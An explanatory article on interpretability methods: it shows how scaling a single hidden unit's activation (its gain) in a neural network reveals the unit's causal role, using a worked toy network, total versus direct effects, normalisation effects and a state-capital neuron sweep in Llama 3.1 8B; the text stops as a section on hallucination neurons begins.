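# Changing the gain of a single hidden unit to find what it controls in a neural network

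## Units, activations and gains

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of calculations. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the results of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. Each hidden unit in these layers computes one number, called its activation. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, without specifying what each hidden unit should do. One way to find out what a unit does is to multiply its activation by a factor, called its gain, while leaving the rest of the network alone, and see how the output changes.

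### Layers, weights and units

A unit in an ordinary layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, a number set by training for that connection, and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. The simplest common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The activation function's output is the unit's activation on the input x, written a(x). Researchers say that a unit fires when its activation is well above zero.

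*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a layer of three units that receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The third has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the next layer on this input.

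A weight belongs to the connection between two units, so it is an outgoing weight for the earlier unit and an incoming weight for the later one. A unit's incoming weights determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights determine how its firing affects the next layer. Much of the difficulty in working out a unit's role arises because the arithmetic does not require any relation between these two sets of weights.

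In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture and yields a map of values instead of a single number. The unit is then the channel that holds the map, and a gain multiplies every value in it. (Usage varies: some researchers, as Feucht and Bau note, keep the word "neuron" for a single position in the map.)

### Logits and the margin

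The last layer of a classifier or a language model produces one score, a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself, and researchers usually work with the difference between two logits. The margin m is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a chosen rival. The first answer is e^m times as probable as the rival, so it is about 7.4 times as probable at m = 2, equally probable at m = 0, and less probable when m is negative.

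*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" for a prompt that begins "The parents". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses the margin between "Scar" and "Simba" for a question about *The Lion King* whose right answer is Scar. Yavuz defines the effect of an intervention as the margin in the unmodified network (the clean margin) minus the margin under the intervention. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the same subtraction for any output measure.

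The effect is the original margin minus the margin after the change, so a unit that supports the first answer can have a positive or negative effect. If removing the unit lowers the margin from 5 to 4, the effect is +1. If doubling its signal raises the margin from 5 to 6, the effect is −1.

### Units in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and gives what is now the usual description of how it changes. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer "reads" it by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding a result, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the initial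 representation and everything the layers have added so far. Attention blocks carry information from one token's stream to another's, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on each token separately.

An MLP unit computes one number per token, its activation. The block multiplies that number by the unit's output vector, a fixed list of weights as long as the stream itself, and adds the product to the stream:

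stream after = stream before + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) describes the feed-forward block using the account in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). That account treats a unit's incoming weights as a key that matches certain inputs, and its output vector as the value stored under that key. Training fixes the output vector, and the input changes only how much of it the unit adds to the residual stream. The unit can therefore move the stream only along one line, in either direction, and has no other way to affect the output.

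Most recent models use gated units instead of plain ReLU units. Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use a version called SwiGLU, according to *Prox* (2026). A SwiGLU unit takes two weighted sums from the stream, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The unit's activation is this product, which then multiplies the output vector. Yavuz counts this quantity as a neuron. Unlike a ReLU unit's activation, it can be negative.

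The same arithmetic gives what a later unit receives from an earlier one. Knittel and Pfister write the contribution as

(activation of the earlier unit) × (its output vector · the later unit's incoming weights) ÷ Z

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The number Z comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream to a standard size before each block reads it. Since Z depends on the whole stream, altering one unit also rescales everything else that later blocks read, normally by very little.

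An MLP block typically has four times as many units as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many units have written to the stream as it has entries. The units' contributions have to overlap, so a unit's output vector alone is a poor guide to where its signal ends up.

### Gain

Changing a unit's gain means multiplying its activation a(x) by a factor g before it is passed downstream. The incoming weights don't change, so the unit still computes a(x) from the input as usual.

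Multiplying a unit's activation a by a gain g has the same effect as multiplying all of the unit's outgoing weights by g. A later unit connected to it by a weight w receives w × (g × a), which equals (g × w) × a. With an activation of 4, a weight of 0.5 and a gain of 3, scaling the activation gives 0.5 × 12 and scaling the weight gives 1.5 × 4, both of which equal 6. In a transformer's MLP block, the unit's outgoing weights form its output vector v, and (g × a)v = a(g × v).

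Scaling a unit's activation by g is equivalent to scaling all its outgoing weights by g. Scaling only one of several outgoing weights tests that connection instead of the whole unit. For a ReLU unit, scaling the incoming weights and bias by g also works if g is not negative, because ReLU(gz) = g · ReLU(z). This method fails if g is negative or the activation function is curved.

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky attached a gating coefficient of this kind to each unit to find out which units a network relied on.

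The value of g divides the possible experiments as follows:

- At g = 1 the network is unmodified.
- At g = 0 the unit passes on nothing, whatever the input. This is the simplest form of ablation, the removal of a unit's signal.
- For 0 < g < 1 the signal keeps its direction and loses strength.
- For g > 1 the signal is stronger than the unit would make it, and it may exceed any value the unit takes on ordinary inputs.
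- For g < 0 the signal is reversed, so that whatever the unit used to add to a later sum it now subtracts. A ReLU unit that fires will then send out a negative number, which it could never do unaided.

Changing a unit's gain does not change the network's output on any input x where the unit's activation a(x) is zero, because g · a(x) = 0 for every gain g.

Notation differs between papers, so a reader can get the direction of a change wrong. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), the new activation is α times the old one, so α is g. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the multiplier is 1 + α. Setting α to 0.5 halves the activation under the first convention and increases it by half under the second.

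### Watching a unit and changing it

A common way to study a unit is to run many inputs through the network, note which ones make the unit fire, and describe what they have in common. This shows what the unit responds to, which depends on its incoming connections, but not how its outgoing connections affect the rest of the network. For example, if a unit fires only on pictures of dogs, it doesn't follow that the network uses it to recognise dogs.

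*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes a construction which shows that a unit's activations do not determine its influence on the network's output. One can add a unit to a ReLU network with any incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero. The new unit may fire on dogs with perfect reliability, but the network's output stays the same on every input. One can also copy an existing unit and halve the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. The original then fires as it did before but has half its former influence.

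Braun and colleagues also altered a trained handwritten-digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units so that its hidden activations on 1,024 training images, laid out together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The classifier's predicted classes on the training set did not change.

The size of a unit's activation is also an unreliable guide to its effect on the network. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation a by a positive number s and dividing its outgoing weights w by s leaves the network's function unchanged, so a unit that reaches 300 in one network may have the same effect as a unit that reaches 3 in another. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how this rescaling affects a pruning method that keeps the units whose activations vary most. After rescalings by factors between 0.01 and 100, the sets of units kept in functionally identical networks overlapped about as much as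 random sets would (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly a third by chance). Rescaling does not change the result of multiplying the activation by a gain g, because s cancels: g × (s × a) × (w ÷ s) = g × a × w.

Inspecting a unit's outgoing weights instead provides part of the missing information, but Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons why large outgoing weights do not prove that a unit matters. The weights' effects may cancel one another. The units they feed may be near saturation, where extra input barely changes their activation, or may themselves have only small outgoing weights. The original unit's activation may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it.

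If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, but a third factor that causes both would produce the same pattern, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They give the example of activations that accurately predict when a language model will refuse a request. Something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal, and further observation alone would not rule that out.

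An intervention can provide causal evidence, which *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes as showing that changing only the internal quantity changes the output in the direction the claim predicts. Networks suit this kind of test unusually well because two runs with the same input and weights give the same output, apart from rounding. If the experimenter changes only the gain, g, between runs, any difference in the output comes from g.

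The experimenter can also set the unit to a constant, which Asiaee describes as cutting its incoming connections and sending the constant downstream. Applying a gain is milder because the unit's signal still varies with the input, except at g = 0.

Neuroscientists have long reasoned in this way from brain damage. After surgeons removed part of the medial temporal lobe of a patient known as H.M., he had severe trouble forming new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts that researchers inferred from this that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. Lesions can support causal claims where brain imaging falls short, according to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*. But nobody can put the tissue back and repeat the test, whereas an experimenter can return a network's gain to 1 at any time.

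### The example network

A network with four hidden units is enough to show how a gain experiment works and several of the ways it can mislead. Three of the units, a1, a2 and c, sit in the first hidden layer and take their values from the input. The fourth, r, is a ReLU unit in a later layer. There are two possible answers, and the output is the margin between them:

r = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 2)

m = a1 + a2 − r + c − 3

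Units a1 and a2 each have two outgoing connections, both with a weight of 1. One goes to r, and the other skips r's layer and goes to the margin, much as a contribution to the residual stream would. Unit r adds a1 and a2 with a bias of −2, so it stays at zero until their total passes 2. Its only outgoing connection goes to the margin, with a weight of −1. Unit c connects only to the margin, with a weight of 1. The margin has a bias of −3, and the network has no layer normalisation.

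The clean input, which is the one under study, has a1 = a2 = 2 and c = 3. Unit r computes ReLU(2 + 2 − 2) = 2, and the margin is 2 + 2 − 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the first answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. A second input, called the contrast input, has a1 = a2 = 0 and c = 3. Here unit r computes ReLU(0 + 0 − 2) = 0, and the margin is 0 + 0 − 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, so the two answers are equally probable.

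In these two runs, a1, a2 and r all have activation 2 when the network favours the first answer and 0 when it favours neither. These activations alone don't distinguish the three units, even though r enters the margin with a minus sign. Unit c has the largest activation of the four on both inputs, 3 each time.

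## Choosing the unit and what to hold fixed

The example network's four units are defined in its equations, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose them. In a trained transformer, an experimenter could multiply several kinds of number by a gain, and for some of them the result would mean little. The experimenter also has to decide where in the calculation and at which tokens to apply the gain, and which other parts of the network to let change in response.

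### Which number to scale

In an MLP block, a gain could multiply either one unit's activation or one entry of the block's output. A set of weights called the down-projection computes the output from the activations, and the output has fewer entries than there are units. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, use "neuron" only for a unit's value after the activation function. Mueller and colleagues also use it for entries of the output.

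The longer list is the better place to look because the activation function acts on each of its entries separately. Suppose a layer of two units has the sums (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same sums become (√2, 0). ReLU leaves that pair unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, and the network applies ReLU only in the set with one axis per unit. The only linear changes of axes that don't change the result are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, and neither affects a gain experiment.

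Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term when something in the architecture makes features, the properties of the input that a network represents, more likely to line up with the axes. By this definition, units in convolutional networks and transformer MLPs have a privileged basis, while word embeddings and the residual stream do not. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) concludes that single units in the MLP's hidden layer are therefore more likely to be meaningful on their own.

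An entry of the MLP's output lacks the special status of a hidden unit. It is the sum of contributions from every hidden unit in the block, and later blocks use it only through weighted sums of the whole residual stream. One could rotate the stream's axes, rotate all the weights that read from it or write to it to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model whose normalisation treated all directions alike, and its test loss barely changed.

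However, training does make some of these coordinates behave differently from the rest. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. With random axes, those values would have been spread across many coordinates. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extremes disappeared from the stream and performance stayed the same. They suspect that the extremes come from the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but they do not consider the matter settled.

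In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another, then checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary, but a difference of 0.02 is a weak reason to build an experiment on one of them.

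Arora and colleagues compared activations with output entries in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the model's preference for the right verb form when they held every other unit at its average value. The sets of activations were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of output entries, and roughly as small as sets of learned features. They hypothesized that the privileged basis explains the difference.

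Even in a privileged basis, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis matters, but that a network does not need one particular basis to reach a given accuracy. A finding about unit 300 in one network is therefore not evidence about unit 300 in a retrained copy.

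Polysemantic units are the main reason for using learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction d is a feature, and its activation f is the amount of it present on the current input. Applying a gain to the feature means changing the layer's activations as follows:

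new activations = old activations + (g − 1) × f × d

This subtracts the feature's contribution at g = 0 and changes nothing at g = 1. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

As Mueller and colleagues point out, ordinary units are part of the network, and an experimenter can go through all of them. There are infinitely many possible directions, however, and finding good ones takes extra training. The learned features may also miss part of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with learned features, and the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of their test prompts. They therefore test their claims by intervening in the original model.

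The choice is simpler in a convolutional network. ReLU acts on each value in each channel's map, so the channels form a privileged basis.

### Before or after the activation function

A gain multiplies the output of a unit's activation function. Scaling the function's input is a different experiment. For example, if a ReLU unit's weighted inputs add up to 5 and its bias is −3, its activation is 2. Halving the activation gives 1, but halving the weighted inputs and leaving the bias alone gives ReLU(2.5 − 3) = 0. Many convolutional networks have a batch normalisation step between the weights and ReLU, and its fixed offset causes the same problem if the numbers before it are scaled.

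Even scaling the whole sum, bias included, gives a different result when the function is curved. SiLU, the smooth function in SwiGLU units, multiplies z by 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). For a sum of z = 2 the two methods give:

| Gain | Scaling after SiLU | Scaling before SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.52 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.76 | −0.24 |

The two methods give the same result at gains of 0 and 1, so you can't tell which one the code uses just by switching the unit off. At a gain of −1, the first method reverses the unit's signal, while the second nearly removes it.

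A SwiGLU unit computes two sums, passes one through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Scaling the other sum by g therefore has the same effect as scaling the activation by g, but scaling both sums does not. For example, if the SiLU sum is 2 and the other is 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Halving only the second sum halves the activation to 2.64, while halving both sums reduces it to 0.73 × 1.5 = 1.10.

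A gated unit's activation can be negative. When the SiLU sum is strongly positive and the other sum is strongly negative, the unit subtracts its output vector from the stream, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). A gain of 2 then makes it subtract twice as much. The same paper notes that reversing the signs of both the output vector and the weights for the ungated sum leaves the unit's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of the activation for a given signal is arbitrary. This doesn't affect a gain, because the two reversals cancel in g × a × v, but clamping the unit at +5 would push the stream in opposite directions in two networks that behave identically.

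### Token and image positions

An MLP unit has a separate activation at each token, and Arora and colleagues treat the same unit at two positions as two nodes. One of their test sentences begins "The secretaries near the cars" and continues with "have" or "has". At "secretaries" and "near", the units that mattered were generally in middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the units that mattered were in very late layers and tracked the form of the verb.

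Changing the gain at one position tests what the unit contributes from that token. Changing it at every position tests the unit's contribution to the whole prompt, which is closer to what people usually mean by its role. However, the second test can combine effects of opposite sign, and it includes the first token, which is often unusual. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium is nearly ten times as long as the others. They also report that the first token receives at least 30% of the attention in more than half of the attention heads. An effect that seems to come from the unit's response to a word may therefore come from its activation on the first token. Repeating the test with the gain unchanged at that token takes little compute.

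Averaging over many prompts requires matching positions across them, since the fifth token may be the subject in one sentence and a preposition in the next. Baroni and colleagues did this in one experiment by writing 480 prompts of fixed length with the names always in the same places. With natural text, the experimenter has to choose positions by their role, such as the last token of the subject.

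For an image, one can scale a channel's whole map or only a region of it, such as the part that covers a dog. Scaling a region creates a step in the map at the region's border, and later filters that respond to edges may react to that step. Bringing the gain gradually to 1 near the border reduces this risk.

### What stays fixed and what responds

People often describe a gain experiment as changing one unit while holding the others fixed. In a feedforward pass, some of the others stay fixed automatically. Earlier layers are computed before the unit's activation, and other units in the same layer don't take it as input. In a left-to-right language model, changing the gain at one token also leaves the activations at earlier tokens unchanged in every layer, because attention carries information only forward in the text.

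Changing a unit's gain can change everything downstream, including the inputs to later units, the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws from each earlier one) and the denominators in layer normalisation. To hold any of these fixed, or "freeze" it, the experimenter has to record its value in the clean run and write that value back in during the altered run.

Each choice of what to freeze excludes some routes from the unit to the output. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their clean values when they change a feature, so their results include what the existing patterns carry between tokens but leave out any change in where the model attends. Within a chosen range of layers, they also hold MLP outputs fixed, apart from the change they are making. In one test, they suppressed features for the word "Analytics" in a prompt that the model completes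 with the acronym DAG. Much of these features' influence passes through other features, in layer 13 and later, that promote the acronym. The measured effect shrank as they extended the range into those layers, because the later features could no longer respond.

In a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, the unit's activation at one step feeds into its whole layer at the next, including itself, so the other units in the layer stay fixed only within a step. A gain applied at every step also compounds. If a unit carries its value forward unchanged, a gain of 0.5 over three steps leaves 0.5³, or an eighth, of the original signal.

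A language model generating text has a similar loop, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. Once the altered run produces a different token from the clean run, their inputs differ, and any later difference reflects both the new text and the gain. The simplest remedy is to measure the margin for the next token only. To study later tokens, one can feed both runs the same text instead of their own outputs.

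### Total and direct effect

Two versions of the experiment are common enough to have names. Let m(x) be the clean margin on input x, let a be the unit, and let L stand for everything later that could carry its signal, including units, attention outputs and normalisation denominators. An arrow means that the experimenter writes a value in, whatever the network would have computed there. The total effect of a gain g leaves L free to respond:

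TE(g) = m(x) − m(x; a ← g·a(x))

The direct effect writes the clean values of L back in:

DE(g) = m(x) − m(x; a ← g·a(x), L ← L(x))

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give equivalent definitions in the notation of causal inference, but they subtract the clean output from the altered one, so their effects have the opposite sign. The names also vary. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues call the effect of changing a unit an "indirect effect", because the unit lies between the input and the output, and use "total effect" for the effect of changing the input itself.

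The total effect can be zero when the direct effect is not. On the clean input, the example network has a1 = a2 = 2, r = 2, c = 3 and a margin of 2. If we set the gain of a1 to 0 and let r respond, r becomes ReLU(0 + 2 − 2) = 0 and the margin is 0 + 2 − 0 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the total effect is 2 − 2 = 0. If we freeze r at 2 instead, the margin is 0 + 2 − 2 + 3 − 3 = 0, so the direct effect is 2 − 0 = 2. The total effect is zero because r enters the margin with a minus sign, so its fall from 2 to 0 raises the margin by the same amount that removing a1 lowers it.

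Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The total effect is the change in the output when the unit's signal changes and the rest of the network runs as usual. Anyone who wants to delete a unit, or to steer a model by amplifying one, needs this number. The direct effect is how much of the clean margin would disappear if only the unit's own contribution to the final sum changed. It is useful for explaining where the clean output came from. With a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, a1 contributes to the clean margin even though deleting it would not change the answer.

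The frozen run also puts the network in a state that no input could produce. It sets r to 2 while the inputs to r add up to only 2, which would normally make r 0. This is fine for splitting the margin into contributions, but the frozen margin does not predict how any working version of the network would behave.

In code, measuring the direct effect takes one extra loop. Here `run` returns every value in the network, and `write` lists the values to overwrite as the pass reaches them:

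```
function total_effect(x, unit, g):
    clean   = run(x)
    changes = { unit: g * clean[unit] }
    altered = run(x, write = changes)
    return clean.margin - altered.margin

function direct_effect(x, unit, g):
    clean   = run(x)
    changes = { unit: g * clean[unit] }
    for each part in everything_after(unit):
        changes[part] = clean[part]
    altered = run(x, write = changes)
    return clean.margin - altered.margin
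```

The list from `everything_after` must leave out the margin, or the second function will always return zero. Both functions should return zero at g = 1, apart from rounding error. A different result points to a mistake in the code.

A unit's place in the network limits which effects it can have. McGrath and colleagues note that only units at the token position where the model makes its prediction can affect that prediction directly, since a signal from any other token has to pass through attention. A unit that tracks the plural at "secretaries" may have a large total effect on the verb, but its direct effect is exactly zero under this definition. Ameisen and colleagues also count a signal that crosses between tokens through a frozen attention pattern as direct, so under their definition the unit's direct effect can be nonzero. Depth also matters. When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole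 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the last few layers, the direct effect made up nearly all of the total effect, since few later layers remained to change in response.

### Freezing the normalisation

The stream goes through layer normalisation one last time just before the model computes the logits. If the experimenter freezes the denominator of this step at its clean value Z, the direct effect of an MLP unit at the predicting position has a simple form:

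DE(g) = (1 − g) × a(x) × (v · w) ÷ Z

Here v is the unit's output vector, and w is the first answer's output weights minus the rival's, with any learned scaling applied. The formula doesn't require a second run, but it omits any effect the unit has by changing Z.

Some units affect the answer almost entirely through normalisation. Suppose a stream has three entries, (4, 3, 12), and one unit supplies all of the 12. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, √(16 + 9 + 144) = 13. The margin between the two answers is the first normalised entry minus the second, or 4/13 − 3/13 = 0.08, and the third entry doesn't contribute directly to any logit. Setting the unit's gain to 0 changes the stream to (4, 3, 0), so the length falls to 5 and the margin rises to 4/5 − 3/5 = 0.20. The unit's total effect is therefore −0.12. If the length is held at 13 instead, the margin stays at 0.08 and the direct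 effect is 0. The unit reduces the margin only by increasing the length that divides both entries.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one such unit in the last layer of a GPT-2 model. Its output vector is unusually large but has almost no direct effect on the logits. Intervening on the unit sharply raised the normalisation denominator and made the model less certain, while the ranking of possible next words stayed largely the same. Stolfo and colleagues compared six of these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen units. They set each unit to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the final denominator free to change and then with it frozen. The two measurements barely differed for the random units but differed substantially for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the change in loss with the denominator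 frozen was only a small fraction of the change with it free.

Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced each denominator with a constant and retrained briefly, which raised the loss only slightly. They then fixed three entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation, as expected if these neurons work through the denominator.

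Freezing the denominator can cause large errors for attention heads, which write far more to the stream than a single unit does, though the random units in Stolfo and colleagues' comparison might suggest it is usually harmless. Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output from the final stream in GPT-2 Small and left the other components' outputs alone. They measured the change in the correct token's logit twice, once with the denominator recomputed and once with it frozen. The frozen estimate was off by 49% of the average effect. They call the recomputed version the direct effect, whereas Stolfo and colleagues, like McGrath and colleagues, use that name for the frozen one, so two papers can correctly report different direct effects for the same component.

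## Sweeping the gain and reading the response

The total and direct effects both depend on the gain, but an ablation measures them only at g = 0. It can't show whether half the signal would have half the effect, or whether the answer would stay the same until the signal was nearly gone. A gain sweep runs the same input at a series of gains and plots the output measure against the gain, giving a response curve.

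### Running a sweep

Before the first run, the experimenter writes down the gains, the inputs, the output measure and the direction the output should move if the claim about the unit is true. If many gains are tested, the output will often change strikingly at one of them, so a result at a gain chosen afterward is weak evidence. The gains should include 0, which ablates the unit, and 1, where the output must match that of the unmodified network apart from rounding. They should also include values on both sides of 1, because strengthening a signal doesn't always have the opposite effect of weakening it.

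```
function sweep(inputs, unit, gains):
    for each x in inputs:
        clean = run(x)
        for each g in gains:
            altered = run(x, write = { unit: g * clean[unit] })
            save(x, g, altered.margin, altered.probabilities)
```

With nine gains and 50 prompts, the inner loop makes 450 runs, which is a small job for one unit. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP units, and sweeping them all would take over 200 million runs. Researchers therefore usually sweep only units they already have some reason to suspect.

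Each input's curve should be plotted separately before averaging, since an average can have a shape that no input has. Suppose that on each of ten prompts the margin drops abruptly from 4 to −4 as the gain falls, at a gain of 0.95 on one prompt, 0.85 on another, and so on down to 0.05. The average declines in small, even steps, so the unit's effect appears proportional to its signal. Averaging can also hide an effect altogether, as when the margin rises with the gain on half of the prompts and falls equally fast on the rest.

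### Choosing the output measure

The same sweep can look quite different in different measures. On the clean input of the example network, multiplying c by g leaves the other three units alone, so the margin is 2 + 2 − 2 + 3g − 3 = 3g − 1. With only two possible answers, the margin also fixes their probabilities:

| Gain of c | Margin | Probability of the first answer | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
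| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | second |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | first |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | first |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | first |
| 2 | 5 | 0.99 | first |

Each step of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the margin, so c's influence on the margin stays constant. The probability rises by 0.35 in the first step and by only 0.02 in the last because the softmax function flattens as the probability approaches 1. The top answer changes only once, at g = 1/3, so it doesn't reflect c's effect on either side of that point.

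The margin is the better measure of the size of a unit's effect, while the probability and the top answer are closer to what a user of the model would notice. The number of prompts on which the top answer changes depends on both the size of the effect and the clean margin. For example, lowering the margin by 1 changes the top answer on a prompt with a clean margin of 0.5 but not on one with a clean margin of 5.

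A margin also compares only two answers. It doesn't change if a unit raises both logits equally, and it doesn't show whether a third answer has overtaken them both. The code above therefore saves the full set of probabilities too.

### What each shape supports

The unit's own signal is exactly proportional to the gain, so any bend in a response curve must come from something after the unit, such as a later activation function, a change in attention, layer normalisation, or the softmax if the measure is a probability.

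A straight line, like the one for c, means that the rest of the network passes the signal on in fixed proportion over the tested range. The effect of c is 2 − (3g − 1) = 3(1 − g), so removing half the signal has half the effect of removing all of it. Here the ablation alone would have been enough to predict the whole line. A straight line doesn't prove that the unit connects directly to the output, because a later ReLU unit that stays above zero throughout the sweep also passes changes on in proportion.

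Some curves rise or fall and then level off. Suppose a unit with an activation of 2 suppresses a later unit, which computes ReLU(3 − 2g). The later unit's activation falls from 3 at g = 0 to 1 at g = 1, reaches zero at g = 1.5, and stays there at higher gains. Such a plateau supports the claim that the unit matters up to a certain strength. If the plateau includes g = 1, small changes in the gain from there will have no effect, even if ablating the unit has a large one.

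A threshold is the opposite pattern, where the curve is flat at first and then starts to move. For example, a later unit that computes ReLU(2g − 1) outputs zero until the gain g passes 0.5. If the threshold is below 1, the scaled unit's normal signal is enough to cross it. If the threshold is at 1.6, the sweep has found an effect that the scaled unit could have with a stronger signal but doesn't have on this input.

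When a curve changes direction, a claim such as "this unit promotes the answer" can hold for only part of the range. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes such a neuron in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The experiment added fixed amounts to the neuron's activation instead of multiplying it, and measured the logit of "Austin" minus that of "the". Adding between 0.25 and 2 raised this margin by about 0.1 to 0.15, while removing the signal or changing it by a large amount in either direction sharply reduced the margin. The increase is small, and the post describes the work as exploratory, done in about 20 hours. A reversal may mean that the signal takes two opposing routes whose balance depends on its strength, or that a large change has pushed the activation outside its natural range.

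On the clean input, the curve for a1 in the example network is flat for gains of zero or more, where r = ReLU(2g + 2 − 2) = 2g and the margin is 2g + 2 − 2g + 3 − 3 = 2. At negative gains, r stays at zero and can't cancel the change, so the curve bends. A unit with a flat curve can still have a role, because another unit may offset the change, as r does here.

### A neuron that promotes state capitals

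Arora and colleagues swept the gain of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

They found candidates by using gradients to estimate each neuron's influence on the five highest logits. This gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six clusters, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079) had the largest estimated influence in the "say a capital" cluster. Its description refers to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals.

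They scaled whole clusters on the Dallas question by −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 and 4. Every cluster except "state" could change the model's top answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model still named a capital, but of a different state. They reported only a selection of the multipliers, so the results show that these clusters can change the answer at some setting, but not how the answer depends on the clusters' strength.

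The sweep of L23/N8079 covered gains from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 on all 50 questions. It measured the probabilities of the capital (Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas) at each gain. For more than half of the questions, changing this neuron's gain alone could flip the top answer from the capital to the state.

The answer that took over is useful evidence. The altered model named the right state instead of its capital, which fits a neuron that promotes capitals as the kind of answer to give. If the neuron had helped to work out which state Dallas is in, we might expect the model to name the wrong state's capital, as it did without the "Texas" cluster. An experimenter who recorded only the margin between Austin and Dallas would not have seen that the model had switched to naming the state.

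The result supports a narrower claim than "this neuron makes the model name capitals", because all 50 questions follow the same pattern and the researchers chose the neuron for its apparent influence on those questions. The size of the majority also depends on how far ahead the capital was in the clean run.

### Scaling a group of neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) swept the gain of a whole group of neurons at once. They searched six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for neurons involved in hallucination, which is when a model gives a plausible but false answer.

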